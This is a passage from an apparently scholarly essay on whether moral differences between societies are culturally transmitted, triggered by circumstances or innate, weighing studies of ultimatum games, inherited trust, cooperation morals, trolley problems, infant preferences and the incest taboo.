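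The anthropologist Dan Sperber criticises the study in Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*. He points out that Yasawans gave much the same mild answer about everything from theft to poisoning, and suggests that they may have thought it proper to point to the middle of the five-point scale. He also doubts that the meanings of "on purpose" or "punishment" are similar enough across languages for a numerical comparison. The theft in the story was between strangers, but nearly all Yasawans know one another, and they think it more acceptable to steal from an expensive tourist resort than from another villager.

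Clark Barrett replied that the team, most of whom are anthropologists, had made the stories as comparable as they could. He accepted that differences in interpretation might explain some, much or even all of the variation. He defended publishing the results without an explanation for each society, because an explanation made up afterwards would probably have been wrong but would still have become associated with the paper. Thom Scott-Phillips, who joined the discussion, asked how differences in interpretation fitted with the paper's main claim. If people understood the stories differently, the variation in their answers doesn't necessarily reflect variation in their moral judgements.

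This criticism seems right for Yasawa. People who ignored intentions would rate deliberate and accidental acts alike, but so would people who were being polite to a researcher. The criticism is weaker for the other societies, where answers did not all cluster in the middle, although translation is still a problem.

Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, examined how people in Madagascar think about incest. They expect it to bring catastrophe even if the couple didn't know they were related. Innocent people suffer, and the whole community has to repair the damage. These people do take intentions into account when judging other kinds of wrongdoing, and they understand that intentions are relevant to incest too. A survey about incest alone could therefore give the false impression that they ignore intentions. Astuti and Bloch argue that incest raises both the question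 of who deserves blame and the question of what such acts would mean for society, and that the second troubles them much more.

*Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* makes the related point that people everywhere judge some acts only by what happened. For example, a driver in London who didn't see the parking sign still has to pay the fine. Societies could therefore all understand the difference between accident and intention but disagree about which offences a lack of intent excuses. That would be a real moral difference, but a narrower one than the Yasawan answers suggest.

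### Could the methods have produced the differences?

Some samples in the first round of games were very small, with only ten pairs of Kazakhs, ten pairs of Torguud Mongols and 15 Quichua who made offers. The researchers also varied the procedure to suit local conditions. One explained the game to the Aché by comparing it to how they share the fat of hunted animals. In Lamalera, players divided packets of cigarettes because playing for money would have looked like gambling. These changes could have created differences between societies' results that had nothing to do with their norms.

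Henrich and colleagues reply that large differences remained when the same researcher used the same procedure. In Henrich's version of the game, offers averaged 26 per cent of the money among the Machiguenga, 34 per cent among the Mapuche of Chile and 48 per cent among graduate students in Los Angeles. The students knew him, as the villagers did, so familiarity with the experimenter is unlikely to explain the gap. Presenting the game to students as a sale by a monopoly seller, played by the proposer, has shifted offers by only about 10 per cent of the money.

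Confusion about the rules is another possible cause. In most places the experimenters tested players beforehand and excluded those who couldn't follow the game. Among the Mapuche, players who understood the game better didn't play differently. Hadza women who learned the game more easily offered more, but they may also have differed in other ways, such as the size of their camp.

The second round used more uniform methods. Its researchers drew random samples of adults in each community, set every stake at one day's local wage, and checked the translated scripts by having them translated back into the original language. The earlier ultimatum game results were replicated at the four sites where the team could compare them. The Au again made fairly high offers despite having almost no involvement in markets. So did the Sursurunga, another New Guinea people, whom the team had added to see whether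 the Au were an exception. The replication makes it unlikely that chance explains the main differences, though several researchers worked on both rounds.

Imperfect methods can hide differences as well. Each person makes one offer and might have made a different one the next day. This randomness increases the variation within each society, which makes societies look more alike than they are. Averages can also hide differences. The Orma and the Au made almost identical average offers, but the Orma refused two of 56 offers, while the Au refused eight of 30, including some very generous ones.

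### Variation within and between groups

In the first round of ultimatum games, group membership accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variance in individual offers, even though average offers in two of the societies were as far apart as 26 and 57 per cent. The other 88 per cent was among people in the same group. The figure of 47 per cent for cooperation and markets referred only to variance between the groups' averages, so it amounts to less than 6 per cent of the variance between individuals (47 per cent of 12 per cent).

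The second round shows the same contrast. Involvement in markets accounted for 52 per cent of the variation between the populations' average gifts in the dictator game. A model that included markets, religion, wealth, age and several other measures accounted for only 10 per cent of the variation in individual gifts.

A statistic called F<sub>ST</sub>, which comes from population genetics, expresses this comparison as a single number:

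F<sub>ST</sub> = variance between groups ÷ total variance

*Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* uses cooperation to explain the two extremes of F<sub>ST</sub>. The value is 0 if every group has the same proportion of cooperators, and 1 if some groups have only cooperators and the others have none.

Suppose 60 per cent of one village think it wrong to marry a cousin, compared with 40 per cent of another village of the same size. If each person scores 1 for thinking it wrong and 0 otherwise, the overall average is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each village's average is 0.1 away from the overall average, so the variance between villages is 0.1² = 0.01. F<sub>ST</sub>, the share of the variance that is between villages, is therefore 0.01 ÷ 0.25 = 0.04. The other 96 per cent is within the villages, even though most people in one village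 think cousin marriage is wrong and most people in the other don't. If the figures were 90 and 10 per cent instead, F<sub>ST</sub> would be 0.64.

In *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope for the evolution of large-scale human prosociality*, Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009) compared the cultural and genetic differences between neighbouring groups to find out whether competition between large groups could have favoured cooperation. In the simplest model of this, which *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes* describes, each cooperator gives something up to benefit everyone in the group. Cooperators then do worse than the free-riders in their own group, so cooperation can spread only if cooperators are concentrated in some groups and those groups do better than others.

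Bell and his co-authors concluded that group selection is much more plausible for culture than for genes, because neighbouring groups differ more in their culture than in their genes. In a passage quoted in Cognition and Culture's *The cultural group selection hypothesis*, they say they have good reasons to think their estimates of the cultural differences are too low.

*Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* reports data on 49 cultural traits in 759 people from the Turkana, a herding people of northern Kenya, and other ethnic groups. Averaged over all the traits, F<sub>ST</sub>, the share of variation that lies between groups, was 0.002 to 0.058 for pairs of clans or territorial sections within an ethnic group and 0.087 to 0.215 for pairs of ethnic groups. So even for the most different pair of ethnic groups, nearly four-fifths of the variation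 was among members of the same group.

A cultural F<sub>ST</sub> of 0.1 is high compared with the genetic differences between neighbouring groups, which makes it large for questions about competition between groups. But at that level, knowing which group a person belongs to is still little help in guessing what they believe. Culture can therefore divide groups much more than genes do even if most disagreement about values is between people in the same society.

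Small differences also add up over many traits, so two peoples can be easy to tell apart even if they overlap on every norm. Suppose the two villages were split 60 to 40 on 49 unrelated questions, instead of just the one about cousins. F<sub>ST</sub> would still be only 0.04 for each question. But a visitor who asked one villager all 49 questions, and picked the village whose majority view matched most of the answers, would be right about 92 per cent of the time. Real answers are not independent. Someone who is strict about marriage is probably strict about other family matters, so a real visitor would do less well.

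The result also depends on where researchers draw the boundaries. Among the Tsimane, a player's village was the best predictor of their offer. The Achuar and Quichua of one settlement in Ecuador often intermarry, yet the Achuar offered 43 per cent on average and the Quichua 25 per cent, although the researcher paired players from the two groups at random. A study that treated Ecuador as one unit would count this gap as variation within a country. In Mongolia, by contrast, the Kazakhs and the Torguud made almost the same offers despite their very different histories.

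For the same reason, culture may explain some of the 88 per cent of variance within groups, since villages, families and congregations can each pass on norms of their own. Personal experience, genes and mistakes in playing the game also contribute to this variance. We cannot assume that learning from others produced all of the 12 per cent between groups, because groups also live in different circumstances.

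### What comparisons of variance leave out

A norm that everyone shares does not vary, even if everyone learned it from other people, as in the imagined world with a single religion. The total variance is then zero, so F<sub>ST</sub> is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Researchers comparing societies would drop a question about such a norm, or never think to ask it. Measuring how much all societies share, and how much of that is innate, requires other evidence.

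Norms that exist in only one place are just as hard to include, because a question has to make sense to everyone in the sample. In Lamalera, set portions of a whale go to the sailmaker, the harpooner, the crew and other members of the community, including some who took no part in the hunt. Asking students in Boston which part belongs to the sailmaker would not be useful. The ultimatum game measured how much Lamalerans offered, which averaged 57 per cent, but did not capture these rules for sharing.

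An average over 49 traits has a similar limitation, since it gives the same weight to a norm that takes a few words to state and one that takes several pages. Two societies might therefore have a low F<sub>ST</sub> even if each has a large body of rules that the other lacks. Measuring how much a Lamaleran has learned about dividing a whale would require writing down the rules.

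## Whether the differences are handed down or triggered by circumstances

Writing down the Lamalerans' rules for dividing a whale would show how much a Lamaleran knows, but not where the rules came from. Perhaps any people who hunted such large animals in such large crews would end up with similar rules. Researchers have also measured differences between places in fairness, punishment and blame, but these too might arise without people having learned them from their predecessors.

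### What a jukebox would have to contain

Tooby and Cosmides use imaginary jukeboxes to show how differences triggered by circumstances could look as if they were handed down. The jukeboxes all hold the same songs, and each has a circuit that chooses a song according to the place, date and time. The songs played in each place therefore change over the years, as fashions do. If someone moves a jukebox from Rio to Beijing, it switches to the song that the Beijing machines are playing, and an observer would naturally suppose that it had copied them.

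Tooby and Cosmides imagined jukeboxes that play different songs depending on the place and time. Every jukebox already contains the songs, so none has to learn them from another. From this, Tooby and Cosmides concluded that social scientists are wrong to assume that whatever varies must be learned.

Evoked differences are triggered by circumstances, so people don't have to hand anything down to produce them. A jukebox that picks its songs by location and date works this way. Someone with a complete description of it could work out what it would play at any place and time. If it holds 1,024 songs, the location and date only have to supply the ten bits of information needed to choose one, because the music is already inside. If moral codes worked this way, surveys could find enormous differences between societies, and an account of how values arise could leave out culture and still be complete.

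A genome that stored a separate moral code for every set of conditions would have to be very large, though. The compact view requires something more like a formula, such as a tendency to share food more widely when hunting is unpredictable, which takes little space to describe and gives different results in different places. Tooby and Cosmides think local ecology may evoke roughly this kind of difference in foragers' attitudes to sharing.

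Boyd and Richerson doubt that innate psychology could supply the details of complicated institutions. They accept that people need an innate psychology rich in information to learn from others, but they argue that most institutions are the work of many people, each of whom slightly changed what earlier people had handed down. Joseph Smith, who founded the Mormon church, combined frontier Protestantism with Masonry, occult philosophy and methods of divining for treasure, and these ideas had already reached families in the parts of Vermont and New York where he lived. A climate or food supply seems unlikely to evoke Masonry in someone who had never heard of it. The argument is weaker for simple attitudes, because an innate response to danger could easily make people in a more dangerous country warier of strangers.

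Most differences are probably partly handed down and partly triggered by circumstances. Nettle (2009), in *Beyond nature versus culture*, treats transmitted and evoked culture as compatible explanations, so the useful question is how much each contributes.

Studying migrants is one way to find out. If present circumstances trigger a value, migrants should lose it soon after they arrive. If childhood circumstances trigger it, migrants might keep it for life, but their children born in the new country shouldn't have it. If parents hand it down, those children should still differ from their neighbours, and perhaps the grandchildren should too.

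### Ancestry against ecology

Researchers can also compare societies that have similar surroundings but different ancestors, or the reverse. Mathew and Perreault (2015) did this in *Behavioural variation in 172 small-scale societies*, using ethnographic records of Native American tribes in western North America. The tribes lived in high mountains, on coasts and in deserts. The topics in the records include technology, settlement, marriage, kinship and ritual, according to ASU News' *How we were raised, not physical environment, explains human behavior*.

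Mathew and Perreault tried to predict which tribes had each of 457 traits, using measures of local ecology, how closely the tribes' languages were related, and how far apart the tribes lived. They counted the last two as cultural history, because related languages suggest common ancestors and tribes that live near each other can copy each other more easily. For each trait, they searched all 131,071 possible combinations of 17 predictors, kept the best one, and added up the sizes of the effects separately for ecology and cultural history. Cultural history had the larger total for 70 per cent of the traits. Perreault told ASU News that this cultural inertia may have lasted up to 15,000 years.

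Towner, Grote and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016), in *Problems modelling behavioural variation across Western North American Indian societies*, reconstructed much of the analysis and called for it to be completely redone. They pointed out that a bigger set of predictors produces a bigger total even if none of the predictors has any real effect. By their count, 11 of the 17 predictors belonged to cultural history, so its total would tend to be larger anyway. The evidence for very old traditions has the same weakness, because the sets of predictors that reached further back into the history of the languages were also larger. Some of the models had plainly gone wrong. The totals for adding salt to food, for example, were in the quadrillions.

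In their reply, *Cultural history, not ecological environment, is the main determinant of human behaviour*, Mathew and Perreault (2016) said that their method rarely keeps predictors that add nothing. They got the same results when they corrected for the number of predictors and, separately, when they left out the 29 traits with extreme values.

These checks answer much of the numerical criticism, but they don't establish what the predictors measure. A handful of ecological measures will miss much of the weather, soil and game that neighbouring tribes share, and the analysis would attribute the resulting similarities to cultural history. As Holman and colleagues note in *Diffusion and Inheritance of Language and Culture*, neighbours may be alike because they copied each other, had the same ancestors or adapted to the same place. On the north coast of New Guinea, where villages speak languages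 from several unrelated families, a series of analyses found that nearby villages had more similar material culture even after allowing for language. Researchers attribute this to copying, though shared local conditions could also contribute.

Neighbouring societies also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones, a problem Francis Galton raised in the 1880s. Suppose one people adopted cousin marriage and later split into ten tribes that all kept it. A study that counted the tribes as ten independent cases would find a strong link between cousin marriage and whatever else the tribes happened to share, such as living near a river.

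Another error inflates the estimated effect of ecology. If a people worked out how to store acorns and taught their children, the practice would be common wherever there were oak trees, and researchers using a statistical model would attribute it to the environment even though every child had learned it. Mathew and Perreault therefore consider their estimate for cultural history conservative. But many of the traits they studied are techniques, such as ways of making baskets, so the results are better evidence of how tribes lived than of what they thought was right.

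*How much cultural variation around the globe is explained by ecology?* (2023) deals more directly with values. It found that ecology explained a substantial amount of cultural variation, even after accounting for similarities between neighbouring and culturally related societies. Its supplementary material describes nine ecological variables and 66 cultural ones, including personality traits, values and norms. On average, current ecological conditions explained 16 per cent of the variation, and average conditions over time explained 20 per cent.

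Some of the other 80 per cent must be measurement error, and some may be a response to circumstances other than the nine the researchers measured, so it can't all be attributed to transmission. The 20 per cent may not be entirely evoked either, since it could include customs that people once developed to suit a climate and have taught ever since.

### Trust among immigrants' descendants

Families who moved from different countries to the same one make a better comparison, because their descendants now live in fairly similar surroundings. Algan and Cahuc (2010), in *Inherited Trust and Growth*, used a long-running American survey that asks respondents whether most people can be trusted and where their ancestors came from. They compared US-born respondents' answers about trust with those of people now living in the 24 countries or regions their ancestors came from, allowing for age, sex, education,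 income, employment and religion.

The result is a slope, which shows how much of a difference between two home countries survives among the descendants. A slope of 1 would mean no assimilation, according to the blog post *Trust Assimilation in the United States*. At that slope, if 60 per cent of people in one country trusted others and 30 per cent did in another, Americans with ancestors from the two countries would also differ by 30 percentage points. With complete assimilation, the slope would be 0 and the two groups of Americans wouldn't differ.

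Algan and Cahuc divided people into two groups by when their families could have brought their attitudes with them. Among the children of immigrants, for instance, those born before 1910 were in the earlier group and those born between 1910 and 1975 were in the later one. As a check, they repeated the analysis after matching people with a randomly chosen country instead of their ancestors' country.

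| Group | Country for comparison | People | Slope | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later | Ancestors' | 4,491 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Later, fourth generation only | Ancestors' | 2,065 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Later | Random | 4,491 | −0.02 | 0.10 |
| Earlier | Ancestors' | 6,535 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Earlier | Random | 6,535 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

In the later group, a gap of 30 points between two home countries corresponds to a gap of about 14 points between the descendants. The random countries didn't predict the descendants' attitudes. Fourth-generation Americans are particularly informative because both their parents and most of their grandparents were born in the United States, so a childhood in the home country can't have directly triggered their attitudes.

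The earlier group is harder to interpret. Algan and Cahuc found no statistically reliable link between its members' trust and present-day trust in their ancestors' countries, and they take this as a sign that trust in those countries changed during the 20th century. Their estimates for individual countries fit this idea. Compared with Swedish Americans in the earlier group, Finnish Americans were slightly less trusting in the earlier group but about 17 points more trusting in the later one, while French Americans went from 4 points above to 5 points below. If sound, these estimates would be striking evidence of transmission, because they would mean that families living in the same country still reflected what their homelands had been like when they left.

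However, the earlier group's slope is almost as large as the later group's, and the main difference is that it is less certain. Müller, Torgler and Uslaner (2012), in *A Comment on "Inherited Trust and Growth"*, also point out that most of the earlier estimates rely on tiny samples. Using home-country surveys they consider more reliable, they found much weaker links between trust in those countries and trust in the earlier group. The evidence from the later group is firmer, but it also has problems.

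People in the same country can live in different circumstances. The 24 groups include Americans of African descent. In the later group, their trust was about 30 points lower than that of Swedish Americans, after allowing for income and the other factors. Many of their ancestors came as slaves, and discrimination continued long after slavery ended. Their wariness may come more from how other Americans have treated them than from anything their ancestors believed in Africa, but an analysis by ancestry would still count it as inherited.

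People also choose which ancestors to mention. Respondents could name up to three countries, and Algan and Cahuc used the one that each person felt closest to. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024) argue in *Migration and the epidemiological approach* that such self-reporting can exaggerate the influence of ancestry. A family that had given up its Italian customs might stop calling itself Italian, so the families still counted as Italian would be those that had kept the customs. Bertoli and colleagues add that studies often can't tell how long ago a family arrived, which can bias the result in the same direction.

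Emigrants also differ from the people who stay behind. Algan and Cahuc considered whether the kind of person who emigrated had changed over time, since people probably had different reasons for leaving Eastern Europe before and after the Second World War. They note that the link also appears in the fourth generation, whose ancestors left much earlier. This makes a change in who emigrated a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out that emigrants differed from those who stayed in the same way throughout.

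Parents pass on genes as well as attitudes, and comparing ancestry groups can't separate the two. Twin and adoption studies are designed to do that.

Even if the whole slope came from transmission, ancestry would predict little about any one person's trust. Algan and Cahuc's model explained 7.7 per cent of the variation in trust between individuals when they used the ancestors' real countries and 6.4 per cent when they used random ones, so the home country's average trust added only 1.3 percentage points. As with offers in the ultimatum game, most of the variation was between people in the same group.

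Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli used a similar method to study work and fertility. According to Algan and Cahuc, Fernández and Fogli found that the mother's country of origin influenced whether women from immigrant families in the United States had paid work. Taking a job has larger consequences than answering a survey question, so it may be better evidence of what a woman values. But it also depends on local wages and what her family can afford. Bertoli and colleagues also use an earlier paper by Fernández and Fogli to illustrate the problem with self-reported ancestry.

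### Diplomats, divided Germany and the medieval Church

Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel studied parking fines among United Nations diplomats in New York, who for years could ignore them because they had immunity. Diplomats from countries with more corruption left more fines unpaid. Once the city gained the power to take away their special number plates, unpaid fines fell sharply. The diplomats had evidently brought some habits with them, but a credible penalty changed their behaviour. They had grown up in their home countries, however, so the study doesn't show whether they had learned these habits from other people or developed them in response to conditions there. Governments also choose their diplomats, who may be richer and better connected than most of their compatriots.

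In Germany, people with broadly similar ancestors lived under different institutions for four decades. Algan and Cahuc cite a 2007 study in which Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln compared East and West Germans and found that communism had deeply changed a wide range of beliefs. East Germans still favoured state intervention more than West Germans did, years after reunification in 1990. This is good evidence that values can change a great deal within a lifetime or two, and that some of the change outlasts the conditions that produced it.

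East German children learned about socialism from teachers, newspapers and youth organisations, so they were also acquiring values from other people, though not the same people as children in the West. Comparing East and West Germans therefore doesn't provide good evidence that circumstances evoked the change. The comparison is also an imperfect experiment, because the two regions already differed before the division and many East Germans moved west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Those who disliked the state most were probably more likely to leave.

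Jonathan Schulz, Joseph Henrich and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the Western Church's medieval bans on marriage between relatives, including cousins, helped to break up Europe's large kin groups. They argued that as people came to live in smaller families and deal more with strangers, they became more individualistic and less conformist. In support, they found links between how long a population had lived under the Western Church, how strong its kinship institutions were, and how its members answered psychological questions and behaved in experiments.

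The main weakness is that the Church did not spread at random. Regions it reached early may already have differed in trade, farming or government, any of which could have affected how people think. Neighbouring regions also share much of their history, so Galton's problem applies here as well, and a map with hundreds of regions may contain only a few independent cases.

If Schulz and colleagues are right, clergy handed down a marriage rule, and life without a large kin group then evoked a more individualistic outlook in each generation. A description of what generates people's values would have to include the rule, but it might not need to include the individualism, because people with the same innate psychology could develop it again whenever they grew up in small families. Evidence that a value has accompanied a tradition for centuries therefore doesn't show that people taught the value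 itself.

### What convergence can show

A slope of 0.46 means that slightly less than half of the difference between home countries survives among immigrants' descendants. The surviving difference is evidence of transmission within families. The rest could have disappeared because of circumstances or because of transmission from outside the family, since immigrants' children learn from teachers, friends and neighbours as well as from their parents. A Norwegian American who trusts people less than Norwegians do may be reacting to American conditions, or may have learned caution from other Americans.

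The speed of convergence would be more informative if researchers could measure it well. A simple response to present surroundings should disappear within one generation of a move, whereas customs that families teach might fade slowly as people marry outsiders and go to school with them. Algan and Cahuc's slope is no lower in the fourth generation than in the later group as a whole, so there is no sign of a steady decline. But the standard error for the fourth generation is so large that the true slope could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.87, which means descendants may have converged almost completely by then or hardly at all.

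The share of the original differences that people hand down could be larger or smaller than 46 per cent. It would be smaller if genes, unequal treatment or selective reporting explain some of what survives. It would be larger if people in the home countries learned their trust mostly from each other and their descendants in America found other people to learn from. For values and norms in general, ecology seems to explain perhaps a fifth of the variation between societies. The available tests can't divide the remainder between transmission, other circumstances and error, so the evidence doesn't support a figure such as "80 per cent cultural".

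The evidence makes it very unlikely that all moral differences are evoked by circumstances. The Achuar and Quichua who shared a settlement in Ecuador made very different offers in the ultimatum game, although only 15 Quichua made offers. Fourth-generation Americans still resemble people in their ancestors' countries, where their parents never lived. Trust is also one of the values that circumstances could most easily evoke, since being cheated will make almost anyone more cautious. A rule that lets a man marry his mother's brother's daughter but not his father's brother's daughter is much harder to explain as a response to local conditions, and so is the rule that gives a sailmaker a share of a whale. Transmission probably accounts for more of such rules than of trust, but surveys seldom cover them.

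## What all societies share and what may be innate

Even if most moral differences between societies come from culture, much of what people value could be the same everywhere, and some of that could be innate. Carruthers, who uses "innate" to mean "unlearned", looks for a combination of three kinds of evidence: natural selection would probably have favoured the trait, people develop it under very different conditions, and it appears in infancy, when they have had little chance to learn it. Universality alone is weak evidence that a trait is innate, since people everywhere carry water in containers but have to learn how to make them.

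### Seven kinds of cooperation in 60 societies

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, argue that morality consists of biological and cultural solutions to problems of cooperation. Using game theory, the mathematical study of how people's choices affect one another, they identified seven kinds of cooperative behaviour and predicted that every society would consider them good. They tested this on ethnographies of a standard sample of 60 societies from six regions. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of material, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year and knew the language.

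Searches for passages about ethics, norms and related topics produced 3,460 paragraphs. Two of the authors decided whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third coder, who didn't know the hypothesis, independently coded the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two considered relevant, and all three then resolved their disagreements through discussion. Of the resulting 962 observations, 961 showed approval of the behaviour. The exception came from Chuuk, in the Pacific, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft as a sign of dominance, though seven other paragraphs showed that the Chuuk respected property.

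| Behaviour | Societies with recorded approval | Share of the 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 | 90% |
| Helping family | 47 | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 44 | 73% |
| Reciprocating | 43 | 72% |
| Respecting superiors | 35 | 58% |
| Being brave | 32 | 53% |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 | 15% |

Many of the gaps probably come from thin records, since societies with more paragraphs in the archive tended to show more of the seven values. The gaps are not evidence of disapproval. Fairness was rare partly because Curry and colleagues counted a division only if it settled or prevented a dispute. The third coder at first also counted sharing in general, which ethnographers often praised.

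The agreement in 961 out of 962 cases is also less surprising than it seems. The coders counted a mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, and an ethnographer who calls something theft implies that people object to it. But a society that despised courage or admired people who neglected their children would have stood out, and the coders found none. This is good evidence against the view that societies could moralise anything.

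### What the shared headings leave open

The coders put both revenge and forgiving someone who apologises under reciprocity, so a society that required a man to avenge his brother and one that required him to accept an apology would both have supported the prediction. In another survey that Curry and colleagues cite, 90 of 168 societies considered vengeance by a kin group legitimate, and 38 of those considered it a moral duty.

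In the study, fairness covered both equal shares and shares in proportion to work. In a comment published with it, the psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another to earn a sum of money. Both players valued fairness, but the one who had worked more thought a proportional split was fairer, while the other preferred an equal one.

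Curry and colleagues acknowledge that societies varied considerably in who could own what, and that some let people own other people. They also had the impression that societies ranked the seven values differently, with some putting family before the group and others the reverse, though their method couldn't measure this. The philosopher David Wong gives an example of such a difference within Confucianism. Confucius said a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, but the later Confucian Xunzi said a son should follow righteousness rather than his father if the two conflict.

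The seven headings may also leave out some shared concerns. Paul Bloom, a psychologist who studies moral development, doubts that any culture is indifferent to rape, infidelity, or what people do with a relative's corpse. Curry and colleagues hope to explain many sexual rules as solutions to cooperation problems, but they accept that this remains to be shown.

Bloom also points out that the theory doesn't specify which parts of morality are innate. Societies could come to share a value in at least three other ways. They may find the same solution to the same problem, such as forbidding robbery because a group that allowed it would soon be in trouble. They may have kept a teaching from common ancestors, though this is less likely because the 60 societies were chosen to be widely separated. Or children with ordinary learning abilities may pick up the value from experiences that all children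 have, such as being hit. The philosophers Jesse Prinz and Kim Sterelny regard the content of morality as learned, and the evidence from the 60 societies doesn't rule that out.

### The moral grammar argument

John Mikhail, a legal scholar and philosopher, and the psychologist Marc Hauser argue more directly that some moral content is innate. They model their argument about harm on Noam Chomsky's argument that children know more about grammar than they could have learned from the sentences they hear.

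1. People, including children, judge unfamiliar cases of harm in a consistent pattern.
2. The pattern depends on distinctions that nobody can see directly, such as whether a death was a means to an end or a side effect.
3. Most people can't state the principle behind their judgements, so adults are unlikely to have taught it to them.
4. What children see and hear would fit many other principles equally well.
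5. Some of the knowledge behind these judgements must therefore be innate.

If this is right, people's judgments of such cases should follow a similar pattern everywhere. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues tested this by giving 70,000 website visitors three versions of the trolley problem, available in ten languages. In each version, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In Switch, someone can divert it to another track, where it will kill one worker. In Loop, the diverted trolley also kills one worker, but his body stops it from reaching the five. In Footbridge, someone can push a large man in front of the trolley. On average across the countries, 81 per cent of participants chose to sacrifice one person in Switch, 72 per cent in Loop and 51 per cent in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries.

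However, the willingness to sacrifice someone varied a lot, and was among the lowest in China and Japan. It tended to be higher in countries where people can easily form new relationships, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.67 for the three versions. Awad and colleagues suggest that people who can't easily replace their friends are more wary of holding an opinion that makes them seem untrustworthy. They attribute the order to basic cognitive processes that people share, rather than cultural norms.

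The participants were all internet users who chose to visit the site, and about a third were young men with a college education. They shared much more culture than the 60 societies in the ethnographic study did. The results also give only modest support to a principle that distinguishes means from side effects. Switch and Loop differ mainly in whether the death is a means of saving the five, and the gap between them is nine percentage points, though many people are unsure how to classify the death in Loop. The gap between Loop and Footbridge is 21 points. The death stops the trolley in both cases, so this larger gap probably has more to do with physically pushing someone.

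Critics of the moral grammar argument mostly attack its fourth premise. The philosopher Shaun Nichols has argued that children could learn fine distinctions through ordinary statistical learning. Suppose a child hears adults condemn ten people, all for causing harm and none for merely failing to prevent it. If the rule covered both kinds of conduct and adults complained about them equally often, the chance that all ten complaints would be about causing harm would be 1 in 1,024. The child could reasonably conclude that the rule is only about causing harm, even if nobody said so. The child would still need to distinguish causing harm from failing to prevent it, and that ability might be innate. But people need it to understand actions of every kind, so it isn't a specifically moral principle.

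Sterelny objects that children's experience is richer than the argument assumes, because adults correct them, explain things to them and gossip in front of them. Edwards's records of toddlers in Kenya and New York State support his claim. Prinz adds that innate dispositions do not amount to moral rules until culture has elaborated them. For example, every culture prohibits some homicides, as Awad and colleagues note, but cultures disagree about what counts as self-defence or provocation and which crimes deserve death.

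These replies show only that the judgements could be learned. Testing whether they are learned would require a record of what children hear about harm, along with the same children's judgements of cases that the record doesn't settle. Even if Mikhail and Hauser are right, a principle about means and side effects doesn't cover marriage, property or what to eat.

### Do infants prefer helpers?

Very young infants have had less time to learn from other people, so their preferences could be stronger evidence of what is innate. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a puppet that tried and failed to climb a hill. One character then pushed the climber up the hill, and another pushed it down. When offered the two characters, both six-month-olds and ten-month-olds tended to reach for the one that had helped.

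*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* proposes a simpler explanation. The climber bounced with a rattling noise after reaching the top, so infants might have chosen the helper because they associated it with an entertaining event. The researchers tested this by showing 48 ten-month-olds, divided into three groups, a climber that bounced at the top, the bottom or both. They concluded that infants prefer whichever character they associate with the bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied with experiments that compared the effects of bouncing and social cues. She argued that infants prefer the helper when the climber looks towards its goal, which helps them see what the climber is trying to do.

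Other researchers then had trouble repeating the original result. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, used animated videos and followed detailed advice from Hamlin, but only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper. The ManyBabies project ran one experiment with hundreds of infants in dozens of laboratories and did not replicate the preference, as reported in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025). According to ManyBabies4, the project's website, the infants watched videos instead of a live puppet show, and the journal accepted the paper in principle before the study began.

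Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, include the ManyBabies study among the failed replications. They argue that the preference for helpful characters still looks robust when these failures are analysed together with the successful studies, which used many different scenes and measures. But researchers are more likely to publish a small study if it finds an effect, whereas a journal had agreed to publish the ManyBabies paper whatever the result. Its failure should therefore count for more than several small successes, at least for the hill scene it tested.

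Woo and colleagues also ran three new experiments with 141 infants aged 11 months. The infants looked more at a puppet that always returned a ball than at one that always took it away. When the puppets acted out of character one time in five, the evidence for a preference was mixed if the exception came last and absent if it came first. If infants can judge only perfectly consistent characters, they would have trouble judging the people around them, who sometimes act out of character.

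An innate liking for helpers would be a useful drive for a moral creature, and it could make children want to help others. However, infants could learn within 11 months that helpful people are pleasant to have around, so the liking may not be innate. Even if it is, it would not settle whom people ought to help or how much they owe them, the questions on which societies differ most clearly.

### Incest as a test case

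The case for an innate basis looks much stronger for the incest taboo. Inbreeding harms offspring, so natural selection would have favoured avoiding it. The anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed in 1891 that people develop a sexual aversion to those they live with as young children, who are usually their siblings, and that the taboo expresses this aversion.

Some of the best evidence for the aversion comes from Taiwan, where families used to adopt an infant girl and raise her with the son she would later marry. Arthur Wolf found that these couples had fewer children and divorced more often than others, unless the husband was at least nine years older. Cofnas (2020) argues in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs* that even if the aversion is real, it can't explain the rule, and he relies on two older objections. Bernard Williams pointed out that people feel the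 aversion towards those they grew up with, but the rule is about relatives. Wolf added that the rule applies to everyone, while the aversion affects only a person's own behaviour. A man who doesn't want to marry his sister has no obvious reason to care whether a stranger marries his own.

The aversion and the rule make different predictions about several kinds of couple.

| Couple | Aversion expected? | What the rules say |
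|---|---|---|
| Brother and sister who grew up together | Yes | Usually forbidden |
| Brother and sister who grew up apart | No | Usually forbidden |
| Unrelated children who grew up together | Yes | Arranged by parents in Taiwan |
| Cousins who grew up apart | No | Forbidden, allowed or encouraged |

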